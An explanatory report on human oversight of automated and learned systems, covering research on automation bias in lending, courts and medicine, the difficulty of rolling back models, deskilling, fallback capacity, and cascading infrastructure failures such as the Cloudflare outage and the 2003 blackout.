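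In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flying task. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and the gauges could not. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

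Despite this, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. But a device that carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88. The aid was wrong on 12% of events. The students corrected 47% of its errors and went wrong on 5.6% of the events it had handled correctly. By the formula, the ratio of the first rate to the second had to exceed 7.3 for the students to improve on the aid. It was 8.3, so their supervision added less than one correct response per hundred events.

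The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. People can evidently rely on a machine that they underrate, which fits an explanation based on attention better than one based on blind trust. The aid followed a script and was not a learned system, but the students saw only its messages, and a learned system's messages could have looked the same.

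In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the score made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. It also affected their predictions for Black and white defendants differently.

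Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in standard categories of cancer risk. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions, and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category for about 80% of images. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct for 20% and the most experienced for 46%. Since the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, the study can't show how many of the difficult images they would have got wrong anyway.

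A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. When the person was stronger, the pair usually beat both, but when the AI was stronger, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone. This is awkward for oversight laws, because organisations tend to install AI where they expect it to outperform their staff. The average loss may be shrinking, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that it disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included.

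### Newer experiments

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assisted estimates, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so on this measure the experts would have done slightly better without advice.

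The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, based on 38 harmful switches in 560 estimates. Those 560 include estimates for which the AI was right and the experts had no bad advice to follow, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent. It seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate, but with so few cases this is only suggestive.

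Recchia and colleagues studied overseers who know less than the system they are checking. They gave 192 people difficult questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was right most of the time but not always. Some participants had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. They did better than the other participants on the questions the model had got wrong, but no better overall. In a second experiment, participants could check the model's answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. A loan officer who searches a file for reasons behind a refusal could easily become more confident in a wrong decision in the same way, since most files contain something that looks like a reason.

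In the largest experiment with bankers, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a lending game or an arithmetic task, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

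A third of the professionals worked alone. The others received grades from a learned system, with scores for each characteristic of the applicant. One version of the system ignored gender and nationality, and the other used them and favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which version they had, yet they followed both to the same limited extent. Even when the system put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the system.

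The discriminatory system still changed the results. Professionals working alone had slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men and chose fewer Italians. This happened even though they had been warned about the bias and ignored much of the advice that would have earned them money. These results suggest that when a bank's officers disagree with a model half the time, this proves very little about whether their judgement is independent. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

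### What happens at real lenders

Real loan officers, unlike the experimental subjects, have information the model doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender where an AI model recommends a decision and an officer makes it. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, such as a shop owner's reputation with suppliers, which is hard to record in a database. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's. The paper's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), give personal connections and pressure to meet targets as examples of how this could happen.

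HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a similar division of labour at a German consumer lender, where analysts review the unclear cases and add facts that the model lacks. Overrides can more easily reduce errors in these cases because the model is wrong more often. If the model is wrong in 20% of unclear cases and 1% of the rest, then to correct as many errors as they introduce, analysts must be 4 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one in the unclear cases, but 99 times as likely in the rest.

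Two further field experiments had encouraging results. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one on loan decisions, in which human reviewers corrected some of the algorithm's mistakes. When they could see the main factors behind its assessment, they made better overrides, though not many more of them. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports on a large European savings bank that gave its bankers the final say over an AI's investment advice. The researchers had worried that bankers would override good advice, but found that they did not.

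An older dataset points the other way. In *Gender and Credit Risk*, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo analysed close to half a million bank loans for which loan officers had both a risk score and a recommendation from an expert system, which usually means software with written rules. Among loans with the same risk score, those handled by female officers had a delinquency rate about 15% lower than those handled by men, and the women followed the recommendations more often. The men's extra overrides may have cost the bank money, but the women may also have made better decisions when they did override, or monitored borrowers more closely afterwards. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

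None of these lenders can fully measure how well its officers perform, because wrong refusals never show up in its repayment records.

### Judges and public officials

Courts offer more evidence because researchers can follow what released defendants do. The tools courts use are usually simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers appear to have fitted the points to past cases with logistic regression, so it is a learned system, but anyone can read its scoring rules. Judges' reactions to it are therefore better evidence of how officials treat statistical advice in general than of how they treat advice they can't inspect.

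The first randomised field trial of such a tool covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw the PSA's recommendation in only some of them. When they saw it, they followed it about 70% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges made about as many errors with it as without it. Departing from the recommendation did no visible harm in that court, and a further analysis found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges because it too often recommended unnecessary cash bail.

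A 2023 working paper by Victoria Angelova and colleagues found worse results among bail judges elsewhere. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files showed aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative, but it matches the finding about soft information in lending that overrides help when the person has relevant information that the system lacks.

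These results are less contradictory than they look, because a judge has many mistakes to correct in a mediocre tool's output but can easily make a good tool's output worse.

Judges sometimes depart from risk scores for reasons other than predicting better. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges often showed leniency to young defendants with high scores. Young people reoffend more often, so these were errors by the tool's standard, but a judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. The departures were harder to defend in Kentucky, where a reform set a recommended bail decision from risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

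Child welfare provides the clearest case of officials catching a system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible neglect see a score from a machine-learning system. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could draw on the caller's account and the family's records. In a separate study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that staff investigated cases involving Black children at a rate 9 percentage points higher than cases involving white children. The gap would have been 20 points if staff had followed the algorithm alone. This shows that staff reduced a disparity, but not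 that each of their changes was right for the child.

The best recent field experiment on whether a model's score changes human decisions is *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), which covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two equally accurate models that gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to more than 70% of applicants. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Applicants were not noticeably more likely to get in when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed widely.

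That is reassuring for an applicant who happened to get the less favourable model, but less so for the university, since a score that hardly affects decisions can't improve them much. The result may not carry over to lending. The university used the score as a rough guide with no cut-off, and its officers read essays and recommendation letters. A loan officer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen has to override that default to approve the loan.

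### When people trust the system too little

Under-reliance appears in too many of these studies to dismiss. It is usually called algorithm aversion, a name Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues gave it in a 2015 paper. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat human forecasters, so people seem to forgive a colleague's errors more readily than a machine's.

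Confidence in one's own expertise has a similar effect. The slides by Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the remark "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". Experienced staff sometimes do have better judgement, as the soft information results show, but an officer without outcome data cannot tell whether this is so. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. They also doubted that an AI could do particular tasks, such as rating an interview.

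Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same office, and even in the same person. Late on a Friday, an officer may accept the model's routine refusals without checking them, but overrule it on the one applicant who made a good impression. The first habit lowers h and the second raises f, so both worsen the ratio. Telling this officer to be more sceptical of the model would probably lead to more correct overrides and more mistaken ones.

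### What laboratory tasks leave out

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the experiments it collected found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. Online workers who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to question a system's output. The few of the nine that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker effects, and all four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

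Training seems to matter as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, West Point participants had about 61% lower odds of following it than the public did, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The plausible range is wide, from 19% to 81%, and people at a military academy differ from the public in more than training. Still, applying results from online workers directly to a bank's credit department would be a mistake.

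Laboratory studies can also overstate how well overseers catch errors. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of images in the main test, and Skitka's aid failed at 12% of events, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. The sessions were also short, whereas an officer who has used a good model for two years has had much longer to stop checking, which is the process Parasuraman and Manzey describe. In Virginia, though, judges' use of the scores declined over time, so growing dependence isn't inevitable.

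This gap in the evidence matters most in control rooms. Field experiments like those in lending and the courts are hard to run there, because researchers can't randomly give half of a grid's engineers a faulty forecast. Serious errors are also so rare that an engineer may go a year without seeing one. The nearest evidence still comes from a few dozen students who watched gauges on a 1990s computer, with a failure every few minutes.

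## Why is it hard to roll back a learned system or return to manual work?

Suppose the bank learns in May that version 8 of its credit model marks down returning parents, and it wants version 7 back. If it kept the file, it can copy the fitted numbers onto a server in seconds. But version 7 ran in the bank as it was in February, and more than the model has changed since then.

### What has to go back together

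The fitted numbers, usually called weights, produce sensible scores only with the inputs, settings and surrounding software they were meant for. The bank might have changed all of the following when it installed version 8.

| Part | Change made for version 8 | What goes wrong if the bank forgets to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New decision trees | Returning parents keep getting bad scores |
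| Input features | Missed phone bills dropped | Version 7 needs a value that no longer arrives |
| Data pipeline, which collects and cleans the inputs | Income recorded after tax, not before | Version 7 treats every applicant as poorer than they are |
| Threshold | Cut-off raised from 7% to 8% | The bank approves people it meant to refuse |
| Other systems that use the score | Credit limits retuned to version 8's scores | Limits come out too high or too low |

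The standard account of this problem is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, which sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned system mixes its inputs together, so the weight it gives to one input depends on which others it has.

Suppose version 7 of a bank's credit model penalizes both missed rent payments and missed phone bills. People who miss one nearly always miss the other, so training splits a 6-point penalty evenly between them. The bank then stops buying phone data, and training for version 8 puts all 6 points on rent. If the bank goes back to version 7 without the phone data, an applicant who has missed both gets a penalty of only 3 points, half of what either version would give with its proper inputs.

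Even correcting a data error can cause trouble, because the model may have adapted to it. Suppose the label "recently unemployed" in version 8's training data covered 1,000 returning parents, 4% of whom defaulted, and 1,000 people who really had lost their jobs, 16% of whom defaulted. The model learned a risk of 10% for everyone with the label. That is unfair to the parents, but it gives the right total of 200 defaults. If the data team fixes the label without retraining the model, the parents' predicted risk falls to 4%, as it should. The other group's stays at 10%, so the model now predicts 140 defaults when there will be 200.

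The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because the bank may not know which systems use the score. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. For example, an engineer in the collections department might find the score in a log and build it into a tool for deciding whom to telephone, without telling anyone. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a recent catalogue of technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), still lists this kind of unregistered reuse.

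A bank can prepare for a rollback by storing each release as a bundle of weights, feature code, settings and frozen copies of any inputs that other teams might alter. It can also restrict access to the model's score, so that teams must register to use it. Both measures cost money, and frozen inputs go out of date. Reversing only part of a release can be worse than leaving the whole release in place, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

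### The Cloudflare outage by the clock

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites. One of its products uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which traffic to block. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. To keep up with new kinds of bot, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes with a database query and sent it to every machine on its network. The software on those machines had room for 200 features, and the model used about 60.

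At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed some database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query then began to return duplicate entries, which took a file past 200 features, and the company's traffic software crashed when loading that file. Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors on customers' sites at 11:28, although its narrative gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began to investigate at 11:32.

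They spent much of the next two hours looking in the wrong places. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. Each good file was in effect an accidental rollback, and the network recovered until a bad file made it fail again. These recoveries made the cause harder to see. They are unusual for an internal fault, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too, and this made an attack seem more likely.

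At 13:05 the team switched two affected services to an older version of the traffic software. This helped, but the older version couldn't use the file either. It gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Customers on that version who blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, without an error page to show that something was broken.

The failures began at 11:28, but it took the engineers 129 minutes, until 13:37, to be confident that the feature file was to blame. They then started work on restoring an earlier one. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and finished testing the old one. At 14:30, 182 minutes after the first failures, they had a good file in place worldwide. A backlog of people trying to log in still overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

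An ordinary database query produced a bad file, and ordinary software failed to handle it. The learned model did not cause the failure, so reinstalling its weights would not have helped. The case still matters for learned systems because they often need fresh inputs, and every refresh is a change that can go wrong.

Cloudflare later redesigned the process, as its *Code Orange* (2026) explains. It had long released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration files like this one everywhere within seconds. Most configuration changes now go out in stages too, and the system reverses them automatically if monitoring detects trouble. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without the check.

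A bank could copy much of this, but those measures wouldn't have caught version 8. Cloudflare's safeguards respond to files that software can't read and to errors that show up within minutes, while version 8 loads normally and produces a plausible score every time.

### What the old version cannot bring back

Once version 7 is running again, the bank will want to train version 9, but its data for March to May are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 returning parents applied in those months and the bank lent to 100 of them. It will learn whether those 100 repay, but it will have no repayment records for the other 900.

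A hundred borrowers are too few to show clearly that version 8 was wrong. If the true default rate is 4%, a group of 1,000 would usually show a rate between 2.8% and 5.2%, well below version 8's estimate of 10%. A group of 100 could easily show anything from almost 0% to 8%, and a bank that saw 8% would have little reason to doubt the model. These 100 are also unusual, since they got their loans through a very strong file otherwise or an officer's support. If they repay well, training may link this to their high incomes and keep the penalty for the months on leave.

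Article 15 of the AI Act may not cover this slow kind of feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues warn that these loops can be harder to detect when an organisation updates its models infrequently, because the distortion builds up gradually.

The bank could leave the three months out of version 9's training data, but it would then lose its most recent evidence about everyone else. Lenders also use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but this depends on assumptions that the bank's own repayment records can't confirm. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. For example, the bank could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants with a predicted risk of 8% to 12%, whom it would normally refuse. If about 20 of them defaulted on loans of €2,000, the bank would lose at most €40,000 and would earn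 interest from the other 180. Responsible lending rules limit how much of this lending it could do.

Reopening the 900 refusals would also help. The bank owes those applicants a new decision anyway, and each loan it then makes will add a repayment record.

### Unlearning and orders to delete

Sometimes a model is trained on data that should not have been used, such as records a company collected unlawfully. Deleting the records doesn't change the model's weights. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without them. This is cheap for a bank's credit model made of 500 decision trees, although the bank still has to validate the result. For a large language model, it can cost many millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning.

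In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, this takes at most about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data. But each model learns from less data, which can make the answers less accurate. The developer also has to choose this design before training begins.

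Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. It is hard to tell whether they have removed the information or only hidden it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of these methods on language models. After applying each method, they trained the models on some of the facts that should have been removed, and the models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on the rest. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a record has been removed from a model just because the model no longer reproduces it.

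Unlearning would do little to fix version 8, whose training data had a wrong label. It would do even less to fix version 9, because removing records can't supply the missing ones.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC over a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the system's images and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2024 that authorities could order a developer to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

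These orders are effective only for what a company can trace. If a bank used an unlawful model's scores to train a second model, an investigator might never find the connection. An order can also hurt deployers that did nothing wrong. For example, a bank that relies on a supplier's model may suddenly have to work without it.

### When the law slows a change

Legal checks on new versions can delay a repair. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider of credit models does the assessment itself, so the delay may be short. For products such as medical devices, the process often involves an outside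 body and can take months.

It is unclear whether reinstalling version 7 would count as a substantial modification. If version 7 had passed its own assessment and the bank could restore everything that went with it, the bank could reasonably argue that it was returning to a system already known to comply. That argument gets weaker with every part the bank doesn't restore. Article 20 requires the provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately, so the provider could have to make the correction at once and also assess it.

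The provider can avoid most of this difficulty by describing the rollback in the original assessment, including the version, inputs and cut-off it would return to, because a change covered there isn't a substantial modification. Under the Act's explicit terms, planned changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial either.

American medical device law has a more developed version of this idea. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 reform, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those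 changes without new authorisation, but anything outside the plan may need a new application.

Such plans work best for foreseeable changes. Anyone could have foreseen that the bank might have to withdraw a new version, even though nobody there foresaw the problem with parental leave.

### Bainbridge's argument about taking over

If every available version is faulty, or the data feed has failed, people have to do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they may do it badly. The paper is about industrial plants, whose automation followed rules that engineers had written, but its argument concerns the operators, so it applies equally to learned systems.

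Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator of an automated plant therefore watches it run and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. She concluded that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again, a point highlighted in *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay that applies her argument to language models.

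Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have less time to think. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

She also saw that the problem could stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and the plant benefits from skills their successors will never acquire. A bank that automates small loans this year still has officers who used to decide them, but in fifteen years it may have none.

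### Do people really lose the skill?

Research on airline pilots partly supports Bainbridge. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This second finding is more relevant to loan officers and grid engineers, because their work is almost entirely mental.

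The study that has attracted the most attention, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced a learned system for spotting polyps. Doctors then used the system on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers measured how often doctors working without the system found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They found one during 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the system was introduced, and during 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

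This was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. The clinics' caseload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this an important gap and doubts that the statistical adjustments removed all the differences between the two groups of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

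In the study's later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. The doctors may have lost skill that the tool only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection whether or not they used the system.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar system. For the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. A modest decline is still possible, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely. The inexperienced doctors' rate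 went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not a clear change once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the system, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the system is removed. The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback, because the people who take over when a system fails will have been using it until recently.

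*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments outside medicine, in which 1,222 people did arithmetic and reading comprehension tasks. People who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have been worse at puzzles to begin with, so the randomised experiments are stronger evidence.

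Neither experiment shows that an expert's skill declines over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about brief experiments in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the research on doctors, treats the Polish study as an early signal that needs confirmation, and Budzyń and two co-authors said much the same in reply to their critics. The evidence is good enough to justify checking whether staff can still work without the system, which is cheap, but a bank can't use it to predict how much skill its officers will have lost by next year.

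### What a usable fallback needs

An organisation may be able to stop a system but not carry on without it, as the Mail & Guardian opinion piece *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* points out. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control".

Returning to manual work first requires enough people to do it. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 applications for small loans a day, and an officer takes 20 minutes to decide each one by hand. Each officer can decide 24 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need 84 officers. If it has only 12, they will decide 288, and 1,712 applicants will join the queue every day. With an old points table that takes four minutes per case, the same 12 officers could decide 1,440. The bank would still have to choose who waits, and it should settle that before the system fails, perhaps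 by putting applicants whose house purchase depends on the loan ahead of those buying furniture. Some systems, such as robotaxis without drivers, have no one present to take over.

Rehiring staff to do the work manually takes time. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing a system doesn't bring back the experienced people it displaced or the unwritten knowledge they took with them.

Those who remain need practice at the whole task. If each officer decided three applications a day without seeing the score, it would take an hour, and the bank would learn how good its officers are on their own. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and keep separate records of performance with and without it. Mitchell,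 Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise want organisations that use AI agents to rotate overseers and preserve their skills in the underlying work. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

Staff should practice the emergency procedures as well as the job. Cloudflare's engineers reach their own tools through Cloudflare's products, so a bad enough outage could lock them out of the systems they need to fix it. After the 2025 failures, the company set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026.

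The fallback also needs information that doesn't come from the failed system. If the bank's feed of credit histories breaks down, neither the model nor an officer with a points table can use it, and the officer needs payslips and bank statements instead. If those documents appear only on the model's screen, the officer loses access to them when the model is switched off. A grid engineer who takes over from a demand forecast needs current load and weather readings, and ideally a simple forecast that runs on separate equipment.

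Time is harder to provide, because the amount available depends on how quickly the failure causes harm. A loan applicant can usually wait a day, but a control room can't, so it needs a fallback for the first half hour while the engineers work out what is happening. A rough forecast that adjusts last week's demand for temperature may be less accurate than the learned one, but it is available at once and the engineers can check it by hand.

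Firms have a financial reason to neglect the skills of the staff who would take over if an AI system failed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats maintaining those skills as a firm's choice and draws on an old result in economics about training. If workers can take a skill to any employer, competition raises their wages to match it, and the firm that paid for the training gets nothing back. Judging a loan from the documents is such a skill. The bank pays for the practice every day but benefits only when the system fails, which may happen after the trained officer has left.

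The law does little to change this calculation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that neither existing business continuity rules nor AI laws require an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. It proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a defined minimum capacity without it, such as enough to authorise payments or keep water flowing. A minimum is a better target than normal service, which few organisations could afford to staff twice. A supervisor could also test it by asking a bank to switch off its model for a morning and counting the decisions the bank still makes.

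## How have local faults spread through automated infrastructure?

Automated infrastructure often gives people very little time to notice and contain a fault, whether it runs on ordinary software or learned systems. If a power grid's control room loses its instruments, for example, electricity keeps flowing through lines that nobody is monitoring, and the failure of one line can overload the next.

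### Tight coupling and common-mode failure

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the classic account of how such faults spread. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack, few substitutes for a failed part and no chance to pause. A power grid is tightly coupled because the current from a failed line moves to the remaining lines at once, whereas lending is loosely coupled because applications can wait. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways operators can't foresee or follow, and adding an opaque model makes a system more complex in this sense. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

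Many units can also fail together without a fault passing from one to the next, because they share a component, a model or a data source. This is called a common-mode failure. Cloudflare's machines, for example, failed because they all loaded the same oversized file.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car stops per evening and a tow truck collects it. Suppose instead that the cars never break down by themselves but all depend on one server, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given evening. The long-run average is still one stopped car per evening, but all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. The city can't detect this risk from breakdown statistics, because in most years the second fleet would have no breakdowns.

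Backups can share a fault too. In August 2023 the computer that processes flight plans for Britain's air traffic control shut down because it couldn't handle a plan with two waypoints of the same name. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. This software followed written rules, but a backup server running a copy of a learned model would have the same limitation. It could take over if the first server broke, but it wouldn't guard against a wrong output because it would use the same weights.

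### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

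FirstEnergy's control room used software that collected readings from the network and raised an alarm when a line failed or neared its limit. Nobody can watch so many readings at once, so operators depend on the alarms. That afternoon the alarm program stalled while processing a single event, and new readings piled up behind it.

| Time | Event | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | No new alarms appear |
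| 14:41 | Main server fails; its programs move to the backup | Operators hear nothing from IT staff |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Screens that normally update every few seconds take up to 59 |
| 15:05 | First major line touches a tree and fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen | IT staff don't ask whether the alarms work |
| 15:32 | Second major line fails | No alarm |
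| 15:41 | Third major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Three major lines are now out | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms have stopped |
| 16:06 | Fourth major line fails | Too late to contain the failure |

The backup server failed because the stalled program moved onto it intact and stalled there too. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the IT staff, who worked on the servers without telling the operators. After the restart, the diagnostics showed every program running, so the IT staff thought they had fixed the problem.

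Several instruments also failed in a way that looked like normal operation. Paper charts in the control room recorded the load on important lines. When the servers stopped, the paper kept scrolling and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

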